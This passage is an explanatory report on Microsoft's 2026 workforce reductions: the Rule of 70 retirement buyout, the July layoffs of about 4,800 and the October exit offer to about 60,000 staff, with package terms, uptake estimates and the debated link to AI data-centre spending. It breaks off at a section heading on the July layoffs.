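# Microsoft's 2026 retirement buyout and job cuts, and their link to AI spending

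## What Microsoft announced in April 2026, and what came before

On 23 April 2026 Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, sent employees a memo offering voluntary retirement to some of the company's longest-serving staff in the United States. In July Microsoft laid off about 4,800 people, and in October it offered a paid exit to about 60,000 employees in four countries. Over the same period it spent record sums on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). Reporters, economists and Microsoft's own executives have given different accounts of how the spending and the departures are connected.

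Microsoft's April offer was a voluntary buyout, in which an employer offers money and benefits to employees who agree to leave. In a layoff, or job cut, the employer ends the job whether or not the employee agrees. Much of the confusion about what Microsoft did in April comes from mistaking the buyout for a layoff.

Microsoft addressed the memo to its staff, and the public learned of it from news organisations that had obtained copies. Coleman wrote that the company hoped to give eligible people "the choice to take that next step on their own terms" (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI*, 2026). To qualify under this "Rule of 70", a US employee's age and years of service at Microsoft had to total at least 70. A worker aged 52 with 18 years at the company would qualify, for example (HCAMag, *Microsoft offers to buy out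 7% of its workforce*). The word "retirement" is a little misleading, because someone who joined at 22 and never left would qualify at 46. Someone who joined at 40 would have to wait until 55.

Employees above the level of senior director and anyone on a sales incentive plan were excluded. Other employees who qualified were to receive the details on 7 May and would then have 30 days to decide. Quartz noted that the financial terms were still unknown in April. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Voluntary Retirement Offer*, they turned out to include cash, healthcare and faster vesting of stock awards, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected the cost to reach $900 million. In the same memo, Coleman announced changes for the people who stayed. Managers would no longer have to tie stock awards to bonuses, so an employee with a strong long-term record could receive stock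 without depending on a single year's review.

Several outlets, including the Washington Examiner and Quartz, called this the first such programme in Microsoft's 51-year history. Bloomberg's source said only that Microsoft had never done buyouts "of this scale", which does not rule out smaller ones that drew no attention. Either way, the method was unusual for the technology industry, where large companies have mostly shrunk through layoffs and by pushing out weak performers. Retirement incentives have long been routine in older industries.

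### What the 7% figure means

The most widely repeated figure comes from Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), which reported that about 7% of Microsoft's US workforce would be eligible for the buyout. Bloomberg had seen the memo, but it attributed this figure to an anonymous person familiar with the planning. Microsoft declined to comment on the buyouts when Fortune (2026) asked.

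Bloomberg took 7% of the 125,000 US employees Microsoft had in June 2025 and got 8,750. That number is less exact than it looks, because "about 7%" could mean anything from 6.5% to 7.5%, or roughly 8,100 to 9,400 people. It equals 3.8% of the 228,000 people Microsoft employed worldwide in June 2025.

At most 3.8% of Microsoft's global workforce could leave through the buyout, because only that share was eligible. The actual number would depend on uptake, the share of eligible employees who accept a buyout. Bloomberg did not report that Microsoft had set a target for departures or that it meant to remove 7% of its employees, which would have meant about 16,000 jobs across the whole company.

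Some accounts nevertheless describe a 7% cut under a "workforce optimisation" plan, which no known Bloomberg report supports. The origin of this version is unclear, but it has several possible sources. HCAMag left the word "US" out of its headline, though its article gave the figure correctly. The claim may also come from the 2025 layoffs, which totalled a little over 15,000 jobs, or about 6.6% of 228,000. The investing site Rallies used the rounded 7% figure for those layoffs in *Microsoft Cuts 7% Workforce While Pledging $80 Billion to AI Infrastructure*. Anyone who saw that headline alongside news of the April offer could easily have confused the two.

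A second Bloomberg story from the same afternoon, *Meta, Microsoft Plan Cuts, Buyouts That May Affect 23,000 Jobs* (2026), may have added to the confusion by combining the two companies' figures into one total. Bloomberg seems to have added 8,000 layoffs at Meta, 6,000 vacancies that Meta would leave unfilled and the 8,750 people eligible for Microsoft's buyout, which makes 22,750. Only the 8,000 people laid off at Meta were going to lose a job against their will.

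### Layoffs before 2026

Microsoft had made large job cuts several times before. The biggest round came in July 2014, five months after Satya Nadella became chief executive. In *Starting to Evolve Our Organization and Culture*, an email to all employees, Nadella (2014) announced that Microsoft would cut up to 18,000 jobs over the following year. Entrepreneur reported that this was about 14% of the company's 127,100 employees. The round was unusual because about 12,500 of the jobs were in the handset business that Microsoft had bought from Nokia that April.

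In early 2023 Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs, almost 5% of its staff, as many technology companies were reversing their pandemic-era hiring. Two large rounds followed in 2025. The first, in May, cut about 6,000 jobs, nearly 3% of the workforce. *Microsoft began its largest mass layoff in years* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the company chiefly aimed to reduce the number of managers. A few weeks earlier, Hood had told investors that Microsoft was "reducing layers with fewer managers". The second round, on 2 July, cut about 9,000 jobs, just under 4% of the workforce (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Cuts 9,000 Workers in Second Wave of Major Layoffs*, 2025). A spokesperson again mentioned layers of management and explained the cuts in almost the same words as in May, citing changes needed to succeed "in a dynamic marketplace". Smaller rounds brought the year's total to more than 15,000, according to *Microsoft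 lays off 9,000 in AI drive* (Edwards, 2025).

Microsoft was not in commercial trouble when it took these steps. Edwards noted that net income in the quarter before the July round rose 18% from a year earlier, to $25.8 billion.

Microsoft kept hiring over the period of these layoffs, so its headcount did not fall by their total. Between the 2014 announcement and June 2025, headcount rose by about 100,000. It was 228,000 in June 2024 and about the same in June 2025, despite the May layoffs, although some of the people given notice in May may still have been on the payroll at the end of June. By 30 June 2026 it had fallen to 223,000. That is a drop of 5,000 over twelve months that began with a layoff of 9,000, so Microsoft must have kept recruiting in some parts of the business while it cut others.

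### The hiring freeze of March 2026

Microsoft stopped hiring in some parts of the business about a month before the retirement offer. The Information's *Microsoft Freezes Hiring in Major Cloud and Sales Groups* (2026) cited three current employees who said executives had told managers in the Azure cloud division and the North American sales groups to suspend new hiring. Candidates who already had a job offer could still join. Executives said they needed to cut costs and raise margins, according to Reuters' summary of the story (Sophia, 2026, *Microsoft freezes hiring in major cloud, sales groups, The Information reports*). Microsoft did not immediately respond to Reuters.

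Divisions outside the freeze kept hiring, including the group that builds Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to the Reuters summary. The Next Web's *Microsoft offers voluntary retirement to 7% of US workers* later went further, saying that Microsoft had explicitly exempted its AI teams. On either account, Microsoft was limiting staff numbers in cloud and sales while adding people to build AI products.

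Microsoft's financial calendar could also explain the timing. Its fiscal year ends on 30 June, so fiscal year 2026 (FY26) ran from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The Information noted that Microsoft often slows hiring or lays people off as the year-end approaches. A freeze in March, a buyout in the final quarter and layoffs in the first week of July fit that pattern, as did the layoffs of May and July 2025. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that AI spending drove any particular cut. But the calendar doesn't explain why Microsoft chose a buyout, which was a break from its practice in earlier years.

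### Meta's cuts on the same day

Hours after Coleman's memo, Meta told its staff that it would lay off about 10% of them, or roughly 8,000 people, starting on 20 May. It would also leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Wagner and Ford (2026) covered both announcements in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending* and described them as efforts to streamline operations and offset the cost of AI.

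Meta's own words support that description. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, wrote that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making". For Microsoft, the reporters inferred the link. In the passages that Wagner and Ford quoted, Coleman wrote about urgency, pace and simplifying the company, and did not mention the cost of data centres. The matching dates encouraged people to read the two memos as one story, even though Meta was dismissing people and Microsoft was asking for volunteers.

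Whether savings on staff can "offset" spending on data centres depends partly on accounting. Most salaries are operating expenses, which Microsoft deducts from its profit immediately. It treats the computing power it uses for research the same way. A data centre is a capital expenditure, or spending on an asset that will last for years. Microsoft deducts that cost gradually through depreciation, a yearly charge that spreads the asset's price over its useful life. Its capital expenditure was $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025, nearly all of it for AI, according to The Next Web.

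Suppose a company pays $6 billion for servers it expects to use for six years. It spends the cash in the first year, but its profit falls by only $1 billion a year for six years. If it spends $6 billion on salaries instead, both cash and profit fall by the full amount immediately. A payroll cut therefore raises profit sooner than an equal cut in server spending.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

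- **23 April:** Coleman announces the retirement offer. Meta announces its layoffs later the same day.
- **29 April:** Microsoft and Meta are both due to report their quarterly results.
- **7 May:** Eligible Microsoft employees are due to receive the terms of the offer, with 30 days to decide.
- **13 May:** LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns, tells staff that it is cutting jobs in engineering, product, marketing and other functions, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s LinkedIn Is Cutting Jobs in Latest Industry Cull* (2026).
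- **30 June:** Fiscal year 2026 ends, with 223,000 people on Microsoft's staff.
- **6 July:** Microsoft announces about 4,800 layoffs, which Insurance Journal (2026) put at 2.1% of its workforce. The company said that AI was not replacing the people affected, as reported by Betz (2026), in *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*.
- **26 October:** Microsoft confirms a second buyout, the Voluntary Exit Offer. About 60,000 employees are eligible, or 27% of the global workforce, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*. They work in the US, the UK, Canada and India, as Stan (2026), in *Microsoft buyouts*, reported.
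- **December:** Employees must decide by this month whether to accept the exit offer. Those who do will leave Microsoft on 31 December.

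## How the spring retirement offer worked

US employees who met the Rule of 70 could take the retirement offer unless they ranked above senior director or were on a sales incentive plan, which ties part of their pay to sales. The seniority cut-off was Level 67 in Microsoft's numbered job grades, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*.

Under the Rule of 70, a year of age counts as much as a year of service. A 60-year-old with 10 years at Microsoft therefore qualifies with 70 points, while a 45-year-old with 20 years has 65 and does not.

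Each additional year of work adds two points, one for age and one for service, so the 45-year-old would need two and a half more years. A person who joins at age *a* and stays reaches 70 points after (70 − *a*) / 2 years, which is 20 years for someone who joined at 30 and 10 for someone who joined at 50. Even someone who started at 18 would be 44 before qualifying, so everyone who received the offer was past 40, the age at which US age-discrimination law begins to protect workers.

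Microsoft described the programme as a one-time offer, so people who fell a point or two short in the spring could not count on another chance. The October exit offer may have given some of them one.

### The terms disclosed on 7 May

GeekWire read an internal summary of the terms, and Halverson's *Microsoft unveils details of buyout push, offers cash and healthcare*, in The Seattle Times, described messages about them on an internal HR site. The fullest account is *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Program* (2026), a blog post by Avier Advisors, a financial advice firm that works with Microsoft employees. The firm was looking for clients, but its figures agree with the two news reports on the points all three cover.

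The cash payment was a lump sum of 8 to 39 weeks' base pay. Employees at Level 64 and below received one week's pay for every six months of service. Those at Levels 65 to 67, which Halverson called director roles, received two weeks' pay for every six months. The 39-week maximum, or nine months' salary, applied to both groups.

Directors reached the ceiling after just under 10 years. Any director aged 60 or younger who met the Rule of 70 had at least 10 years of service, and so received the full 39 weeks. At Level 64 and below, reaching the ceiling took 19.5 years, so service beyond 20 years did not increase anyone's cash payment. The 60-year-old with 10 years of service would get 20 weeks' pay at Level 64 and 39 weeks' pay at Level 65.

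Health cover could last up to five years. Microsoft paid for the first year, and the leaver paid the full premium after that. The first 18 months of cover ran under COBRA, a US law that lets people stay on a former employer's health plan for a limited time. An ordinary leaver's cover would then end, but the retirement offer let people stay on the plan for up to 42 more months at the same self-pay rates, until 1 July 2031. Avier Advisors warned that the extended cover would stop earlier for anyone who became eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance that most Americans get at 65. A 62-year-old could therefore expect about three years of cover.

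Much of a long-serving employee's pay at Microsoft comes as stock awards, which vest (become the employee's property) in stages over four or five years. Employees who leave normally lose any unvested stock. Under the retirement offer, awards kept vesting for six months after an employee left, or for twelve months for those with at least 24 years of service.

Some older employees did better because of a separate, permanent policy. Under what Avier Advisors calls the "55 and 15" rule, an employee who leaves at 55 or older with at least 15 years of service keeps all stock awards more than a year old, and they vest on their original schedule. For the retirement offer, Microsoft extended this treatment to people within a year of meeting the rule. Anyone who met the 55 and 15 rule also met the Rule of 70, since 55 and 15 add up to 70.

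Employees had until 8 June to accept. They had until 22 June to sign a separation agreement and release, in which they gave up legal claims against Microsoft, and until 29 June to change their minds. The last working day for those leaving was 1 July, the first day of fiscal year 2027 (FY27). GeekWire found no apparent restrictions on taking another job afterwards. Halverson noted that the message to staff did not cover this, but that Microsoft had said in 2022 that it would stop enforcing noncompete clauses against most of its US employees.

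The cash was not much better than what Microsoft pays people it lays off. Avier Advisors reported that the standard layoff package for Levels 65 to 67 uses a similar pay formula. In the past, however, laid-off employees received only six months of paid health premiums, with no extended cover after COBRA ran out. The volunteers' main advantages were therefore health cover and, for some, stock. But People Matters, citing Business Insider, reported that the severance terms for the July layoffs mirrored those of the retirement offer. If so, an eligible employee who turned down the offer in June and was laid off in July would have left with much the same package.

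### What the package was worth to one employee

A hypothetical engineer has worked at Microsoft for 18 years. She is at Level 64 and earns a base salary of $208,000, or $4,000 a week. Her health plan covers her husband. She holds 400 unvested shares, all from awards more than a year old, and 100 of them will vest in the six months after she leaves.

The salary is a guess, but the other figures have some basis in Microsoft's own documents. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators, shows 78 million unvested shares at the end of June, or about 350 per employee. The company bought back its stock that spring at monthly average prices of $396 to $417, so $400 a share is a reasonable estimate. Microsoft's *Cost of COBRA coverage* lists 2026 premiums totalling $1,903.96 a month for medical, dental, vision and wellbeing cover for an employee and spouse on the Health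 Savings Plan. That is about $22,800 a year if the rates do not rise in 2027.

The table shows what the offer adds, before tax, compared with simply resigning on the same day. Only her age changes between the columns.

| | Age 52 | Age 54 | Age 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash (36 weeks' pay) | $144,000 | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| First year of health cover | $22,800 | $22,800 | $22,800 |
| Stock she would otherwise lose | $40,000 | $160,000 | $0 |
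| **Total** | **$206,800** | **$326,800** | **$166,800** |

At 52 she receives about a year's salary. At 54 the offer is worth far more, because she is within a year of meeting the 55 and 15 rule and so keeps all 400 shares. At 55 she already meets the rule and would keep the shares if she retired without the offer, so the stock terms add nothing. The offer was therefore most valuable to people just short of the existing threshold.

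These totals exclude her annual bonus, which Avier Advisors said leavers would receive with their last pay. They also exclude the right to buy four more years of group health cover, which could matter a great deal to someone of 52 with a medical condition. In exchange, the 52-year-old gives up her salary and 300 shares worth $120,000 that she would have received by staying. Whether $206,800 is a good deal for her depends mostly on how much longer she meant to work.

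### Changes to pay for those who stayed

Coleman's April memo separated stock awards from bonuses and reduced the number of pay levels from nine to five, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees*. The pay levels seem to be different from the job grades, since Microsoft still used grades such as Level 64 and Level 67 when it set out the retirement terms two weeks later. With fewer levels, managers have fewer distinctions to draw between employees, but the steps between levels may be larger.

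Stock that vests over four or five years gives employees a reason to stay, because they lose the unvested part if they resign. Microsoft no longer tied stock to bonuses, so managers had more freedom to use it to keep particular long-serving employees while the company was offering thousands of others money to leave. Coleman's published remarks don't suggest that she meant the two measures to work together, but an eligible employee weighing the offer in May would have had reason to ask how much stock they could expect if they stayed.

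### How many people accepted

On 6 July, five days after the leavers' last day of work, Coleman told staff in *The latest in our company transformation* that "more than 30% of eligible employees" had chosen to take part. She gave no exact number.

Thirty per cent of the 8,750 people Bloomberg estimated were eligible is 2,625. The true figure could be somewhat lower because Bloomberg's estimate is rough, or higher because each extra percentage point of uptake adds almost 90 people. Coleman would probably have said so if uptake had reached 35%, which suggests that between 2,600 and 3,000 people left. The lower figure is about 1.2% of Microsoft's global workforce and 2.2% of its US workforce. More than two-thirds of eligible employees were still at Microsoft when the July layoffs began.

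The headcount that Microsoft published for the end of FY26 still includes the employees who took the offer, because they did not leave until 1 July. According to the Form 10-K, the company had 121,000 US employees on 30 June, down from 125,000 a year earlier. None of that fall came from the retirement offer. The volunteers' departures count towards the further drop in headcount that Hood had forecast for FY27.

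Coleman cited the programme as one way Microsoft was trying to reduce the need for job cuts, and wrote that the company would "continue exploring similar approaches". The same memo announced about 4,800 layoffs. Microsoft has not published the number it originally planned, so it is unknown how many more there would have been without the volunteers. The offer also could not have helped everyone at risk. Coleman wrote that the July cuts fell mostly in the commercial and Xbox organisations, and salespeople on incentive plans were not eligible for the spring offer.

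### The $900 million estimate and the final cost

Hood gave her $900 million estimate on the 29 April earnings call, describing it as a one-time cost in the quarter ending 30 June. She put about $350 million under cost of goods sold and the other $550 million under operating expense (Microsoft, 2026). Cost of goods sold covers the expense of delivering products and services, including data-centre operations and customer support.

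The $900 million charge was small for Microsoft. Halverson pointed out that the company's profit in the previous quarter was $31.8 billion. Hood expected capital expenditure of more than $40 billion in the quarter of the charge, or about $900 million every two days. She also expected the full-year operating margin to rise by about one percentage point, even after the retirement costs.

The timetable allowed Microsoft to charge the cost of the offer to FY26 and begin FY27 without the salaries of the employees who left. Under US accounting rules, a company generally records the cost of a voluntary exit programme once employees have accepted and it can estimate the amount. Employees could change their minds until 29 June, the day before FY26 ended.

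The programme cost less than Hood had forecast. In its results release of 29 July, Microsoft (2026) listed "lower-than-expected expenses related to the Voluntary Retirement Program" among several items that had moved its profit away from the April guidance. The release did not say how much lower the expenses were. The Form 10-K gives no separate figure for the programme either, and does not mention it when explaining the year's rise in operating expenses.

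Other items make the figure hard to work out. The release also named a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's investment in the AI company Anthropic, and severance and impairment charges at Xbox. All three items together added 27 cents to earnings per share. Across about 7.45 billion shares, that is $2 billion after tax, or roughly $2.5 billion before tax at the 19% rate Hood had forecast. This is about $700 million less than the Anthropic gain, so the Xbox charges must have exceeded the saving on the retirement programme by that amount, assuming that there were no other items and that the same tax rate applied to all of them. The size of each remains unknown. Total operating expenses don't help to work it out, because they grew by 10% in the quarter, as Hood reported on the July call (Microsoft, 2026), against the 7% or so she had forecast in April.

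If Microsoft had spent the full $900 million, each departure would have cost about $343,000 with 2,625 leavers, or $300,000 with 3,000. The actual average must be lower. Microsoft probably would not have listed the saving unless it added at least one cent to earnings per share, which takes about $90 million before tax. On that assumption, the programme cost at most about $810 million, or $310,000 for each of 2,625 leavers.

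The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that fewer people accepted than Microsoft had expected, and this may well be right. But Microsoft has not published the two assumptions behind Hood's estimate, the number of leavers and the average cost of each. If it expected an average cost of $206,800, the value of the package to the hypothetical 52-year-old, then $900 million would have covered about 4,350 people, or half of those eligible, and actual uptake would have been far below plan. If it expected $300,000 each, the same money would have covered 3,000 people, or 34%, and uptake would have been close to plan.

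The number of volunteers could have matched the forecast but cost less than expected if more of them came from the lower grades, where the pay formula was less generous, or had joined Microsoft late in their careers. Hood may also have chosen a cautious figure, since she gave it eight days before employees saw the terms. A fall in the share price would have made the stock terms cheaper, but this explains little, because Microsoft paid an average of $399 for its own shares in April and $396 in June.

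The lower cost suggests that Microsoft did not get many more volunteers than it expected. Extra departures would have pushed the total above $900 million, unless the average departure cost much less than the company had assumed.

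## The July job cuts and the October exit offer

On 6 July, five days after the spring volunteers left, Microsoft laid off about 4,800 people, or 2.1% of its staff worldwide. Most of them worked either in the commercial business, which sells Microsoft's products to companies and other large customers, or in Xbox, the video-game division. Coleman warned in the same memo that "other parts of our business will need to make similar changes".

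Xbox lost far more people than the commercial business. *Microsoft offers voluntary exit to 60,000 employees* (Mithun MK, 2026) reports that Xbox accounted for 3,200 of the 4,800 job cuts. The rest of the company lost about 1,600. Microsoft later cut another 268 jobs at Xbox.

Xbox had financial troubles of its own. Soni (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted a June memo by the division's new head, Asha Sharma, who said the business needed a "reset" and that its profit margin had fallen to 3%. Excluding the games publisher Activision Blizzard King, Microsoft had spent over $20 billion on Xbox in five years, while the division's annual revenue fell by nearly $500 million. Xbox would probably have faced cuts even without an AI boom. But AI did hurt it indirectly. Data centres need so many memory chips that chip prices have surged, and Microsoft had to raise console prices when demand was already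 weak.

*Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay* (Tilo, 2026) describes what laid-off US employees received, based on Business Insider's reporting. They stayed on the payroll for at least 60 days, the notice US law generally requires before a mass layoff. Microsoft calculated their cash payments with the same formula as in the retirement offer, and their stock kept vesting for six or twelve months. The health cover was shorter, with Microsoft paying for six months, after which people could buy another twelve under COBRA.

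Tilo called this package more generous than those of other large companies. It is more generous than Salesforce's, which ranges from 9 to 30 weeks' pay, but Meta pays 16 weeks plus two more for each year of service. Microsoft pays employees at Level 64 and below only two weeks for each year, so they would get more cash under Meta's formula however long they had worked.

### Redeployment, the studios and the Frontier Company

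Coleman said that, among other steps to avoid layoffs, Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year, 500 of them in July. That total is nearly as many people as it laid off on 6 July, but the two numbers are hard to compare because redeployment leaves headcount unchanged and Coleman did not say how many of the 4,000 would otherwise have lost their jobs. Some may have made the kind of internal move that happens every year at a company this large.

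Four game studios were to come under new management, and Coleman hoped this would preserve their projects and intellectual property. She presented the change as an alternative to job cuts, so the studios' staff are probably not among the 4,800. If the studios leave Microsoft altogether, its headcount will fall by the size of their staff, but those employees will not be counted as laid off.

In the commercial business, Coleman linked the cuts to the Frontier Company, a division that Microsoft had announced the week before. Its engineers work alongside customers to help them adopt new technology. Microsoft put $2.5 billion into the division, according to the trade publication CRN. The commercial business was therefore changing the kind of people it employed as well as cutting jobs. Coleman did not say whether anyone who lost their job could have moved to the new division.

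### Whether the retirement offer reduced the layoffs

As Millward noted, GeekWire reported that the retirement programme helped to reduce the number of layoffs. Coleman's memo implies the same, but neither gave a figure. The claim is plausible because Microsoft had its volunteers' answers by 8 June, four weeks before the layoffs, and could have taken names off its layoff list.

Between 2,600 and 3,000 people took the retirement offer, which sets a rough upper limit on the number of layoffs it prevented. If each departure had saved one job, Microsoft would otherwise have laid off between 7,400 and 7,800 people in July. The offer probably saved far fewer jobs. A volunteer leaving the finance department would not have saved a game designer's job at Xbox unless the designer could move into a vacancy the departure created. Some volunteers must also have held jobs that Microsoft still needed to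 fill.

The spring rules excluded some people who might have volunteered. Tilo reported that Kevin LaChapelle, a vice president at Xbox, announced he had been laid off after 37 years at the company. With that much service he would easily have met the Rule of 70, but he was almost certainly too senior for the retirement offer.

Together, the volunteers and the people laid off in July made up about 3.4% of the 223,000 employees Microsoft had on 30 June. Without new hiring, their departure would have reduced headcount to roughly 215,000.

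### The exit offer of 26 October

Less than four months later, Microsoft made a Voluntary Exit Offer to about 60,000 employees, or 27% of its staff, nearly seven times as many people as in the spring. It was open to participating teams in the US, the UK, Canada and India. The offer had no age or length-of-service requirement, and Microsoft said performance was not a factor. Stan reported that it was open to everyone up to Level 70, which includes general managers and some vice presidents but not corporate vice presidents. New entrants start at Level 59, so the offer covered most of the career ladder.

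Microsoft described the terms as equivalent to its standard severance. A spokesperson told Herrera (2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*) that in the US this meant at least eight weeks' pay, continued stock vesting, health care and career services. Mithun MK, citing Business Insider's review of the offer documents, reported that employees up to Level 67 would get the same cash as people laid off in July, while those at Level 68 would get a full year's salary. The package did not include the extended health cover that volunteers had received in the spring.

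*Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Avier Advisors gave a different pay formula of two weeks' pay for every six months of service, with no lower rate for junior grades. The firm may have been describing only the director grades, for which the two accounts agree. Avier also reported that anyone who accepted could not return to Microsoft for two years.

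The terms outside the US are less clear. Severance varies with local law. Microsoft had published no figures for individual countries when Kanchwala described the offer in *What Are The Details Of The Voluntary Exit Package*, the day after it launched. Ingham still found no public terms for the UK on 2 December.

Most reports put the deadline in the first week of December, but Avier Advisors gave 9 December, followed by seven days in which employees could change their minds. US law may explain Avier's dates. An employer that asks a group of workers aged 40 or over to give up age-discrimination claims in an exit programme must give them at least 45 days to consider the offer and seven to revoke their acceptance. 9 December is the 45th day, counting from the day of the announcement. Deadlines may have differed in other countries, and the Free Press Journal gave 1 December for India. Everyone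 who accepts is due to leave on 31 December.

Mithun MK reported that Microsoft told The Register it did not classify the programme as a buyout, because it was paying people nothing beyond standard severance to leave. It is still a buyout in ordinary usage, since people who resign do not normally get severance. But the lack of extra pay may reduce the number who accept. Microsoft has not ruled out further layoffs, as Kanchwala noted, so an employee who expects to lose her job anyway could wait, keep drawing her salary and probably receive much the same package later.

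### Which teams could take the exit offer

The head of each business decided whether its staff could take part. Microsoft has not published a list of teams. The known details come from its spokespeople and from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters and The Verge.

According to those sources, the participating teams included Copilot, "AI experiences", finance, human resources, Xbox, and Windows and Devices. The Verge's sources also named CoreAI, which builds AI tools for software developers. Security, marketing, the commercial business and the quantum computing group did not take part. Microsoft confirmed that the sales organisation was not taking part and that some data centre staff were not eligible.

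John (2026), in *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*, read the list as a rough guide to which employees Microsoft most wants to keep, namely those who run its data centres, sell to businesses and protect customers from attack. He added that the list does not neatly separate AI winners from losers, because people who build Copilot could also leave with a package.

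The pattern looks stranger given what Microsoft did earlier in the year. In March it froze hiring in its North American sales groups while the Copilot group kept recruiting, yet in October it offered Copilot staff money to leave and did not offer it to salespeople. Xbox and the commercial business both had layoffs in July, but of the two, only Xbox received the October offer. One possible explanation is that the commercial business had finished its cuts for the time being and could not risk losing more people while it reorganised around the Frontier Company. Coleman said "customer commitments" helped determine which teams took part, which fits that explanation. A team's inclusion does not prove that Microsoft wants it to shrink, since managers may replace the people who leave.

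### The two offers compared

The spring column in the table is based on the terms that GeekWire and Avier Advisors reported in May. The cash and health cover terms apply to US employees.

| | Retirement offer (April) | Exit offer (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was eligible | US staff up to Level 67 whose age plus service came to at least 70, except those on sales incentive plans | Staff up to Level 70 in participating teams in the US, UK, Canada and India |
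| Number eligible | About 8,750 | About 60,000 |
| Cash | 8 to 39 weeks' base pay | 8 to 39 weeks' base pay up to Level 67; a year's salary at Level 68 |
| Health cover | One year paid, then up to four years at the leaver's own cost | A fixed period; standard severance in July gave six months paid, then up to twelve at the leaver's own cost |
| Stock | Six or twelve months' further vesting, and easier access to the 55 and 15 rule | Six or twelve months' further vesting |
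| Expected uptake | Not published | Under 5%, or fewer than 3,000 people |
| Actual uptake | More than 30%, or about 2,600 to 3,000 people | Not published by 4 December |

### How many people are likely to accept

A spokesperson told John that 3% to 5% of people took up similar offers elsewhere in the industry, and that Microsoft expected less than 5% of the 60,000 to accept. Hood wrote to staff that she expected "very few people" to go. If Microsoft is right, about as many people will leave through the exit offer as through the retirement offer, or fewer, even though the exit offer covers a much larger group.

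Millward got a very different number, 18,000 departures or 8% of Microsoft's workforce, by applying the spring acceptance rate of 30% to 60,000 people. He presented this as what would happen if the rate were similar, but there are good reasons to think the rate will be much lower.

OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026) reported that Microsoft expected a smaller share to accept partly because it had made the spring terms more generous to encourage people to leave. For some employees, though, the difference is modest. The hypothetical engineer of 52, at Level 64 with 18 years of service, would have received $206,800 in the spring. On the July severance terms, at the same share price, she would get $195,400, made up of the same $144,000 in cash and $40,000 in stock but only $11,400 of health cover. She would lose the right to stay on the company's health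 plan for years afterwards. At 54, her package would fall much further, from $326,800 to $195,400, if Microsoft did not repeat its spring concession on the 55 and 15 rule.

The bigger difference is who received the offer. Everyone eligible in the spring was past 40, and many were close enough to retirement to stop work with some help. The October offer also went to people in their twenties and thirties, who would mostly need another job. A 30-year-old earning the same $4,000 a week, with three years at Microsoft, would get six weeks' pay under the formula, which the minimum raises to eight, or $32,000. If she takes more than two months to find a job that pays as well, the cash will not cover her lost salary. She would also give up any stock that had not vested by the end of the extra period, and Microsoft's share price had just reached a record high, according to ABC News' *Microsoft offers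 quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026).

Many of the people most likely to leave had also already left through the spring programme. About 6,000 of those eligible for it stayed at Microsoft, at least until the July layoffs. Some of them could take the exit offer, but they had recently turned down better terms. If all 6,000 were eligible again and 30% accepted, that would be 1,800 people, and Microsoft's forecast would allow fewer than 1,200 acceptances among the other 54,000, or about 2%. To reach Millward's 18,000, those 54,000 would have to accept at the same 30% rate as people who had been near retirement.

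Senior staff could raise the total somewhat. Executives at Levels 68 to 70 were not eligible for the retirement offer, and a year's salary might persuade a long-serving general manager to leave. But too few people work at those levels to bring the overall rate near 30%.

There is also reason for caution about Microsoft's forecast. The spokesperson did not name the companies behind the 3% to 5% range, so outsiders cannot check it. Microsoft also has good reason to predict few departures, having just offered to pay a quarter of its staff to leave. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer*, reported that Microsoft expected a much smaller share to accept than in the spring, but that is also the company's own expectation. Still, a low figure is believable because the package is no better than ordinary severance and was offered mainly to people who are not about to retire.

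Microsoft had published no actual uptake figure by early December. Ingham, on 2 December, and Devadasan K P (2026), in *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees*, on 4 December, gave only the forecast. If Avier Advisors has the dates right, US employees can still withdraw their acceptance until 16 December, so a final count is impossible before then. In the spring, Coleman announced the uptake a week after the last day to withdraw.

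## How Microsoft explained its decisions

Microsoft never gave one shared reason for the retirement offer, the July layoffs and the exit offer. Coleman wrote to employees about choice, changing customer needs and new skills, while Hood spoke to investors about pace, agility and a smaller workforce.

### April: choice, pace and agility

Coleman presented the retirement offer as a benefit to long-serving employees, who could decide for themselves when to go. Her comments on the company itself were mostly about speed. In the memo that Wagner and Ford quoted, she wrote that she had "never seen the company move with this level of urgency and pace" and that Microsoft would have to simplify to keep it up. Warren (2026) reported in *Microsoft offers voluntary retirement to long-serving employees* that the memo's changes to pay were meant to recognise "high performance".

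Hood used similar language on the earnings call six days later. She said headcount had fallen over the past year "as we focus on building high-performing teams that operate with pace and ..." (Microsoft). She forecast another decrease in FY27 and presented it as a result of how Microsoft wants to operate. The company would keep changing how it worked in order to move faster, she said, "and therefore, we expect headcount will decrease year-over-year".

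Hood had been saying much the same thing for a year. In April 2025 she told investors that Microsoft was "building high-performing teams and increasing our agility" by removing layers of managers, as Fortune (2025) reported. This partly supports Microsoft's account, since the policy predates the buyouts. But the workforce was growing when she said it, with headcount in March 2025 2% higher than a year earlier, so a wish for agility can't by itself explain why headcount later began to fall.

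As late as July 2025, Nadella told staff that headcount was "relatively unchanged" despite the layoffs, according to Fortune (2025). With Hood's forecast nine months later, Microsoft changed what it told people to expect.

### July: "not being replaced by AI"

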